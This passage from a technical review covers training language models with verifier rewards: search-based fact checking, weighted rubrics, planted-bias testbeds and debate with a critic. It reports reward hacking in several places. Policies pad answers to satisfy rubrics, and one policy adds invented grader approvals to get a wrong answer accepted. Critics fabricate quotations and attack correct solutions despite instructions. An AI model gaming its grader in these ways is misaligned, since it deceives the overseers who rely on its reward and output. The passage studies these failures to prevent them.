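$$w = \min\left(1,\; 2^{-\lfloor (t - t_{\min})/2 \rfloor}\right)$$

where t is the number of calls in this attempt, and $t_{\min}$ is the number in the shortest correct attempt at the same claim. If that attempt took five calls, others get the full bonus for five or six calls, half for seven or eight, and a quarter for nine or ten. Attempts with three calls or fewer get no bonus and don't count towards $t_{\min}$, so the model can't earn it by guessing immediately. A wrong verdict earns at most 0.20 in total, so a quick wrong verdict never beats a slow right one.

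Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 57.7% to 70.4%, while the average number of calls fell from 9.9 to 9.1. On one benchmark, the share of repeated searches and page visits fell from 8.3% to 0.2%. Accuracy gains were much larger on the kinds of claim included in the training data, such as numerical claims, where accuracy rose from 64.5% to 86.9%. On climate claims, which weren't included, it rose only from 43.7% to 47.2%.

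The model had most trouble learning when to answer "not enough information". On one benchmark, ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 66.2% to 71.6% but lowered a score that counts all four verdicts equally from 46.5 to 37.8, because the model got better at common verdicts and worse at rare ones. Wang and colleagues raised the second score to 52.2 by combining the search bonus with larger updates for claims whose correct verdict was "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information".

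*ToE* (2026) addresses one-sided searching more directly by giving its verifier a separate action for seeking evidence against a claim. The verifier stops after five searches. Both systems check fixed claims, so their results don't show how accurate either would remain as the reward for training a policy.

### What documents can't settle

Some true claims have no source. DeepFact-Eval can't run experiments, so it can't resolve questions that published research leaves unanswered or disputed. If a reward counts claims without a source as errors, as VeriScore's does, the policy learns to repeat what has already been published. If the reward lets them pass, as the contradiction check does, the policy could learn to invent facts too obscure to appear on any retrieved page. Chen, Asai and colleagues' policy doesn't seem to have done this, because their final tests counted unsupported claims as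 false and the share of such claims still fell.

When sources disagree, the verifier has to judge which are more reliable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to source reliability. The citation reward in *DR Tulu* checks only as far as the passage, so an accurate summary of a badly run study gets full credit.

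Retrieved text can also mislead the verifier. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single plausible document that conflicted with the other records often led research agents to a wrong answer, sometimes after they had found the evidence against it. Stronger verification recovered much but not all of the lost accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' comparisons, web search raised GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 56.3% to 65.0% but, for unclear reasons, lowered its accuracy on health claims from 61.5% to 55.9%. The risk of being misled is greater in training, because a policy that chooses its own citations may also choose part of what the verifier reads.

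Searching for evidence also doesn't establish which facts matter. A treatment plan could describe ten trials accurately but omit a drug interaction that would harm the patient, and every claim in it would pass the verifier's check.

### When the policy can search too

In both factuality experiments, the policy answered from memory and only the verifier had documents. A policy that writes research reports also has a search engine, so the verifier's advantage is smaller. The verifier can still search for the exact claims in a finished answer and read more pages than the policy. It can also combine findings from several attempts, which Shao and colleagues say gives it "privileged information".

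Pooling helps most while the policy is still poor at searching. If each of eight attempts has a 30% chance of finding a crucial paper, at least one of them finds it 94% of the time, so the verifier usually has a paper that most of the attempts missed. Once each attempt finds the paper 90% of the time, pooling adds little. The 94% figure assumes that the attempts miss the paper independently. If the search engine ranks it on the tenth page, all eight will probably miss it, and so will a verifier that uses the same engine.

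*DR Tulu* includes the most direct test of the verifier's access to documents. Shao and colleagues trained policies for 500 updates with fixed criteria, which the criteria writer produced either with search results or from memory. The policy could search in both cases. Specific facts that a good report should contain appeared in 56% of the criteria written with search results, compared with 22% of those written from memory.

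| Criteria | Average of four benchmarks | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7 | 37.5 |
| Written from memory | 55.6 | 34.8 |
| Written from search results | 56.7 | 37.9 |

The average difference is only 1.1 points, and on a test of scientific literature reviews the criteria written from memory did slightly better. The medical result is more interesting because training with criteria from memory made the policy worse and training with search results didn't. All the training questions were about scientific literature, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a verifier with medical documents could do.

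Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained a policy against a verifier that had no documents, and the share of false claims rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. But that verifier rated general quality rather than accuracy, so the lack of documents may not have caused the rise.

A second experiment in *DR Tulu* suggests that the verifier doesn't need to be more skilled than the policy. Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT-4.1 models that wrote and applied the criteria with Qwen3-8B, the model they had trained the policy from. After 1,000 updates, the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. When writing criteria, Qwen3-8B also saw only the finished reports, not the pages they drew on, so part of the 1.3-point difference may come from missing information rather than lower skill.

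## Splitting quality into a checklist of criteria

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. The verifier marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. The lists of criteria in *DR Tulu* are rubrics, and many other developers use them for tasks without an answer key. Each criterion gives the verifier a narrow question, and anyone can read a rubric to see what the training rewards.

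### Scoring two answers by hand

Mahmoud and colleagues calculate the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a medical rubric. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis and a base deficit of 40. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast can cause harm.

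Suppose answer A shows this calculation and recommends 150 mEq without further explanation. Answer B restates the patient's data, shows the same calculation, says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution, warns about overcorrection, and then recommends the full 780 mEq.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | 5 | 0 |
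| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fault: doesn't mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 23 | | 13 | 11 |

A gets a reward of 0.57 and B gets 0.48, a narrow margin given that B recommends five times the reference dose. If the verifier overlooks the second half of the fourth criterion and credits B for showing the calculation, B's reward rises to 0.61 and B wins.

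In that case the verifier gives credit for a criterion the answer didn't meet, a mistake that a more accurate verifier could avoid. The rubric itself can also be at fault, because it leaves out something important or gives it too little weight, and a more accurate verifier can't fix that. Here B loses the points for the right dose because it gives an overdose, but no criterion penalises a dangerous dose.

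### Gains from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. In one comparison, they tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote:

| What the verifier received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference, only a request for a rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
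| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

In the main experiments, the best rubric method beat simple ratings by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main HealthBench results, so part of that gain could come from exploiting the grader. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more trustworthy because the questions have an answer key.

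For research planning, there is evidence from human experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a model to extract a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each of several thousand published papers. A frozen copy of the original policy then graded the policy's plans. This verifier was no more skilled than the policy had been at the start, but it could see the criteria. A plan earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and keeping costs down.

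Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained policy's plan 70% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, so this is evidence only that they looked better to experts, who had 45 minutes per comparison. The experts preferred the trained policy's plans only 36% of the time when judging feasibility. The verifier did not detect this weakness. Its ratings for cost and effort rose during training, while ratings from a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, fell. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) describes this kind of exploitation, which a rising total score can hide, and proposes balancing the dimensions of a rubric.

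After about 120 updates, the verifier's overall scores also began to diverge from Claude's, and the plans gained unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from update 100. They had also capped plans at 750 words, because early runs had produced much longer ones. The experts' verdict applies to a policy whose training was stopped early and which couldn't use the most obvious exploit, writing very long plans.

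### How often the verifier gives undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b) on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, to separate verifier errors from faults in the rubric. A panel of stronger models from three companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verifiers' marks but supplied no reward. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while the strong one agreed on 92.1% in both domains.

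The share of newly won credit that the whole panel rejects is the *exploitation rate*:

$$E = \frac{\sum w_k N_k J_k}{\sum w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. $N_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits criterion $k$ now but didn't 25 updates earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members say that the answer doesn't meet it. If a policy has won new credit worth 200 points since the last check, and the panel unanimously rejects 80 of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The science runs followed the pattern already seen in medicine:

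| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Answers vary from one check to the next, so some new credit is due to chance, and the rise is more informative than the level. The panel's scores levelled off under the weak verifier while the verifier's kept climbing, but the two rose together under the strong verifier.

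To find out why the verifiers gave undeserved credit, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 cases. In 36.0%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them, as with the bicarbonate calculation. In 34.6%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29.4%, the verifier matched the answer to the criterion too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or anything on the right topic.

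The proportions were nearly the same for both verifiers and barely changed during training. A stronger verifier therefore seems to have the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. Adding a second verifier would give less protection than its accuracy implies, because both would tend to be lenient on the same answers. Splitting criteria with several parts into separate ones might prevent many errors of the first kind, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. Language models explained and sorted the errors, so the categories may be too broad to show real differences between the verifiers.

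### When the rubric rewards a worse answer

The most important result for scaling comes from the medical policy trained against the strong verifier. The panel compared its answers with those of the original model, once with the rubrics and once without them. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

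| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same models made both comparisons, so a lack of skill can't explain the reversal. Any verifier that applied these rubrics faithfully would probably have rewarded the same changes.

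Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is the mix of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't test the explanation by retraining with different weights.

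Only 3.6% of the weight required the verifier to check for itself whether the answer was true, so a search engine or code interpreter would have affected little of the reward, however well the verifier used it.

Training against a stronger verifier instead of the weak one still reduced the fall in the overall rating, from 2.3 points to about 1 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. The reversal was also milder on HealthBench, where the physicians' rubrics give 22.5% of the weight to avoiding faults, and the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

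### Can a panel of models supply the gold reward?

The panel consists of language models, so it may share the verifiers' errors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel members and the verifiers with human experts on about 3,200 marks in each domain, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights met and unmet criteria equally. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The human experts' marks therefore support the conclusion that the weak verifier is worse.

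But the strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel members. We therefore have little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree, and the verifier's exploitation rate of 15% to 28% may include many cases where the verifier was correct. The experts also marked ordinary answers from older models, so their marks don't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy that has learned to satisfy a rubric.

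The comparison without rubrics is harder to defend because no experts repeated it. The instructions also favoured shorter answers by making conciseness one of the five qualities to rate and telling the panel to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors. Some of the preference for the original model therefore came from the instructions. But all three models also rated the trained policy's answers as less accurate, which the preference for short answers doesn't explain.

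*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal. After a four-billion-parameter policy was trained on medical rubrics, its ordinary HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right, for example by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. When told only that a baby had a fever, the policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

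DeepSeek-V4-Pro, itself a model, also graded these answers, so this evidence only partly answers the objection. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a second model compared medical answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of pairs. In dialogue and creative writing, both preferred the trained policy. Human experts also preferred the trained policy's research plans, so rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. The damage seems to depend on the domain, and perhaps on whether developers cap answer length and stop training early.

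### Changing how the points add up

Under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for a serious omission with easy points, as B did in the bicarbonate example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy could therefore gain reward by dropping its most important recommendation and naming a relevant item it doesn't analyse.

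The proposed remedy is to sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. Training with these groups gave a score of 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and the ordinary score rose to 35.0. Making the answers 42% shorter had no effect on the score on the physicians' criteria.

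The untrained model still scores much higher, at 54.1, so grouping recovers less than half of the loss. Grouping can also underrate good answers. If the right dose and the reason for it form one group, answer A gets no credit for its correct dose because it doesn't give the reason.

### Hiding some of the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric unchanged but ignore a random part of it at each update. They score all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria so that GRPO compares them fairly. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, an answer that leads its group by five points on one criterion loses its whole lead half the time. An answer that leads by one point on each of five criteria keeps at least part of its lead 97% of the time. Both keep half their lead on average, but the reward for the lead on a single criterion varies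 much more. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

The policies were trained against GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the gold reward on separate benchmarks. The table shows gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, updates 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
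| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after the peak. In science, a developer who trained on the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have a much better policy than one who used dropout and kept training. Dropout is therefore most useful when nobody can tell where the peak is, as is usual without a gold reward.

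The medical gains may also be due to chance, since nearly every result comes from a single run. With a four-billion-parameter policy, 50% dropout added 3.0 points in the first run, but a second run scored 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The gains of six to seven points in science are more convincing. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a lower medical score than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

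Some rubrics have overlapping criteria, which weakens dropout. In the medical training data, the rubric for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury, has 16 criteria, several of which ask for much the same ages. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved on ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain depends on comparing with the weaker of the two four-billion-parameter runs.

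They also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ. Its late medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 for the unchanged rubric. They suspect the extra weight falls on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

### Penalising faults and rewriting the rubric

If rubrics mostly reward content, adding criteria for faults may do little to correct this. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria from their rubrics, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They think that a model writing a rubric in advance struggles to predict which mistakes a policy will make. The penalties may also be too small to matter. In the bicarbonate rubric, a response loses only one point out of 23 for failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

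*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric after mistakes appear in training. At each update, a model compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote with access to the rubric. If the policy's answer seems to exploit a criterion, the model rewrites that criterion or adds a veto, which sets the reward to zero for any answer that violates it. Otherwise, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a new or sharper criterion. A veto on dangerous doses would have reduced answer B's reward to zero, regardless of its other points.

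CARE was the only method in the comparison whose win rate against GPT-4.1's answers, as judged by Gemini 3 Pro, kept improving for all 300 updates. But it needs good reference answers, and a developer training the strongest available model has no better model to write them. The model that looks for exploits can also miss some.

Other methods change the rubric at different points. *DR Tulu* adds criteria based on several of the policy's attempts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria and reweight groups of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. This repair could be combined with dropout or later revisions, but it can't address mistakes that appear only during training.

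### Planting a known bias in the verifier

A real verifier has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which they choose the bias. The reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J + 0.5\,b$$

where $J$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second verifier finds the planted feature in the answer. The features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The difference between the two scores shows directly how much reward comes from the planted bias. The ordinary score may contain biases of its own, so it is only an approximate gold reward.

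A four-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs:

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Update at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
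| Medicine | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers early in training. If it appears in 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. Within each task, exploitation began sooner when the ratio was higher. This is likely because rewarding good answers also reinforces whatever features they contain, as in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, such as some features being more common to begin with. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature's rarity explains the two runs without exploitation.

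After that, how fast an exploit spread depended partly on how hard it was to write. When asked directly, the original model produced the fixed format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The fixed format spread most slowly, and changing the size of the bonus made little difference to its speed.

Medical training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score fell to 36.1. The testbed could show whether remedies such as dropout or vetoes prevent such a drop, but so far Wang and colleagues have used it to test detection. An AI agent that saw only the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores estimated when exploitation began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 updates.

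## Adding a critic that argues against the answer

A critic reads the policy's finished answer and argues that it is wrong, whereas a rubric describes faults in general terms, usually before the policy has answered. The verifier considers both the answer and the critic's argument before it grades. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debates of this kind, with a person deciding who wins.

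The critic can be a copy of the policy. A frozen verifier doesn't improve during training, so as the policy improves, it can make mistakes that the verifier can't spot. A critic that shares the policy's parameters improves along with the policy, so the verifier gets more capable help as its task gets harder. If real flaws are easier to demonstrate than invented ones, the policy's surest way to win is to give an answer without flaws.

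Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who reads a single written argument can settle any problem in the class NP, such as whether a very large sudoku has a solution. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and is almost certainly much larger. PSPACE includes the problem of who wins from a given position in many games. The debaters supply the moves, and the judge only has to check where one line of play ends. Real models don't play perfectly, and the only experiment in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues also warned that the training process could be unsafe even if the final strategies were good.

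Two approaches from 2024 came closer to today's experiments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about a text, but gave each debater an answer to defend, so the models weren't learning to produce better answers. In prover-verifier games, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a small verifier could follow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that those games optimise for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions.

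### One exchange

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the most thorough test so far of using a critic during training. One policy, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as both answerer and critic. It solved a contest mathematics problem, then read the solution as the critic and wrote an objection of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A smaller frozen verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the final answer was right.

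If r is the share of verdicts in the answerer's favour, the answerer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. Six favourable verdicts out of eight give the answerer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards always add up to 1, so one role can gain only if the other loses the same amount. The researchers used the answer key to measure accuracy but never to train these policies.

An exchange from late in training shows how the critic can help. The task is to find the smallest possible value of E × F, where E = x/y + y/z + z/x and F = y/x + z/y + x/z for positive numbers x, y and z, and E + F = 8. Since F is 8 − E, the product is E(8 − E), which is smallest when E is as far from 4 as possible. The answerer worked out that E can't be less than about 3.62, assumed that it could equal that value, and got a product of about 15.86.

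The critic objected that E can never reach 3.62, and the verifier confirmed this. At that value, each of the three ratios in E would have to be about 1.208. But their product must be 1, and 1.208 cubed is 1.76. The verifier therefore rejected the answer.

The true minimum is about 15.97. The verifier tried several times to find it and failed, but it could still reach the right verdict because the critic had given it a much narrower claim to check.

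### Training with and without the critic

To track exploitation, Kenton and colleagues measured how closely the verifier's verdicts matched the truth, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{h - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

Here p is the share of answers that are right, q is the share the verifier accepts, and h is the share that are both right and accepted. An MCC of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts have no relation to the truth.

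Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 63 of them along with 15 of the 30 wrong ones. If it later accepts 97 answers, 69 right and 28 wrong, its accuracy falls only from 78% to 71%, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls from 0.44 to 0.14. Accuracy barely reflects the fact that the verifier now accepts nearly everything.

Without a critic, the proxy reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy rose briefly and then declined. The policy had learned to add text written as if by the grader, or by an opponent who could find no fault. About 90% of answers contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. In one problem about the order in which a secretary types letters, the policy answered 128 instead of 704, then added a long series of invented approvals, and the verifier accepted the answer. The verifier's written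 judgements shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run.

With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the impersonation didn't appear late in training. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy trained with the answer key. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the verifier alone and training with the answer key.

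The two-point gain comes from four runs with a critic and three without. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that the peak is really higher with a critic, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

Accuracy after the peak matters more than the peak itself. The researchers found each run's peak by checking its answers against the key, and an unverifiable domain has no key. A developer there would see only the proxy reward rising and would probably keep training past the policy that scored 72.6%, without knowing to save it. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak through many further updates, so training for too long did little harm.

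Achieving this stability slowed training, because Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles in balance and used only half of each batch to train the policy to solve problems. They can't fully explain why the critic keeps the verifier accurate, or why accuracy plateaus below the level achieved with the answer key.

Simpler remedies did worse than the verifier alone:

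- When the verifier compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy exploited it faster, because the verifier often chose for reasons other than correctness.
- When the policy had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

In preliminary runs, adding a critic was no better than having none if the critic didn't learn or if debates could end in a draw.

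Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, and the results suggest why exploitation is hard to contain. The policy did much better on training problems than on new ones when the answer key provided the reward, but the gap was much smaller when the verifier did. Learning to convince a verifier apparently carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does, perhaps because the same trick works on every problem.

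### Weaker verifiers and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the verifier by turning off its reasoning and limiting its judgement to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic still helped, but the weakened verifier's judgement held up much less well than the standard verifier's had with a critic. Letting the answerer reply to the critic helped further, and the weakened verifier then trained a policy almost as accurate as the one the standard verifier had trained with a critic alone.

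With the weakened verifier, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote its accusations in bold capitals, and the answerer learned to reply in the same style in its rebuttals. Even so, adding the rebuttals seemed to bring the verifier's focus back to the mathematics. Rebuttals did not help the standard verifier in preliminary runs, presumably because its judgement was already reliable with a critic alone.

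This result gives some support to the original hope that debate can make up for a weak verifier. It also fits the view that a verifier's errors matter more than its general skill, since that skill was the same with and without the rebuttal.

### A critic that exploits the verifier

The word limits were essential. In early runs without them, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the verifier favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. They think that, with current models and rules, the critic will exploit the verifier by default unless developers restrict what the critic can write.

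The reward explains much of this. Suppose the verifier would accept a right answer in all eight verdicts. A critic that confirms the answer earns 0, while one that makes up a minor objection and changes two verdicts earns 0.25. Confirming a right answer can never earn more than attacking it successfully, so training teaches the critic to stop confirming right answers. In some runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the verifier, but it still learned to attack correct solutions, as it did when instructed to argue against the answer.

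The same pressure can override bad instructions. When the researchers told the answerer to give wrong answers and disguise the mistakes, it did so at first but soon learned to solve the problems correctly, because right answers won more often.

A critic's false objections don't necessarily ruin the training signal. Suppose the verifier alone accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, but with an aggressive critic it accepts 70% and 25%. It now rejects many more right answers, but the difference between the two acceptance rates, which the policy learns from, has grown from 15 points to 45. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the verifier accepts 5% of both, the difference is zero and the policy can't learn to prefer right answers.

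Developers also need only the answerer after training, so Kenton and colleagues discard the critic and any rebuttals at deployment. A dishonest critic therefore matters to them mainly if it distorts the answerer's reward. This is reasonable for short mathematical solutions, but both roles share one set of parameters, and nobody has shown that a model that learns to bluff as a critic won't bluff in its other work.

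Word limits can also keep the critic from making a valid but complicated objection. A hundred words are enough to say that E can't equal 3.62, but they may not be enough to explain why a long treatment plan misreads the trial it relies on. A stronger verifier might be able to handle longer objections without being misled by them.

Even an honest critic may have trouble persuading the verifier. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic when the verifier reached the correct verdict, whether the answer was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying answers correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, so the difficulty lay in persuading the verifier. They suggest that the verifier's verdicts may be too noisy for the critic to learn from, or that the verifier rarely changes its initial judgment.

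Wells and colleagues, whose experiment Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, got more mixed results. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as answerer and critic on school competition problems, with either the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the original Qwen model as verifier. The answers improved, but the critic learned to condemn nearly every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the verifier increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with more turns, the critic at first agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the final turn, when the answerer could no longer reply.

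Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the task. The Qwen policy could already solve most of the problems, and Wells and colleagues had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which may have weakened it artificially. In both experiments, though, the main danger was that the critic would mislead the verifier, which it did unless word limits prevented it. The improved answers in Wells and colleagues' experiment also fit the earlier finding that a harsh verifier does limited damage while it still ranks answers in roughly the right order.

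### When a verifier can use a critic's help

Elasky and colleagues tested what a verifier needs to benefit from a critic, without training any models. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote answers and criticised them, and a weaker one judged whether they were right. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The baseline was a verifier that was given only the answerer's defence of its answer. The table shows the change from this baseline in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

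| Verifier | Answerer and critic | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced the verifier's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points, which is encouraging for training.

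The critic helped only when it was better than the verifier at telling right answers from wrong ones and the verifier checked what it wrote. Neither condition held when gpt-oss-20b was the verifier. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, it worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one, as it began summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later version of the work, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability for the verifier. Both descriptions are hypotheses, because they are based on only five pairings.

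In the successful pairings, the verifier's accuracy ended up within three points of the critic's. A verifier could reach that accuracy by copying the critic's verdict, which works well when the critic is free to agree with the answer. A critic trained on a reward of 1 − r almost always disagrees, so its verdict contains almost no information and the verifier has to judge the argument. Elasky and colleagues' gains may therefore shrink once the critic is trained on that reward.

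They also found that rebuttals made no difference. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment reports more varied results from 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof questions. The group simulated training by choosing the answers that won most often, from up to 20 per question. On programming, choosing by the verifier's judgment alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

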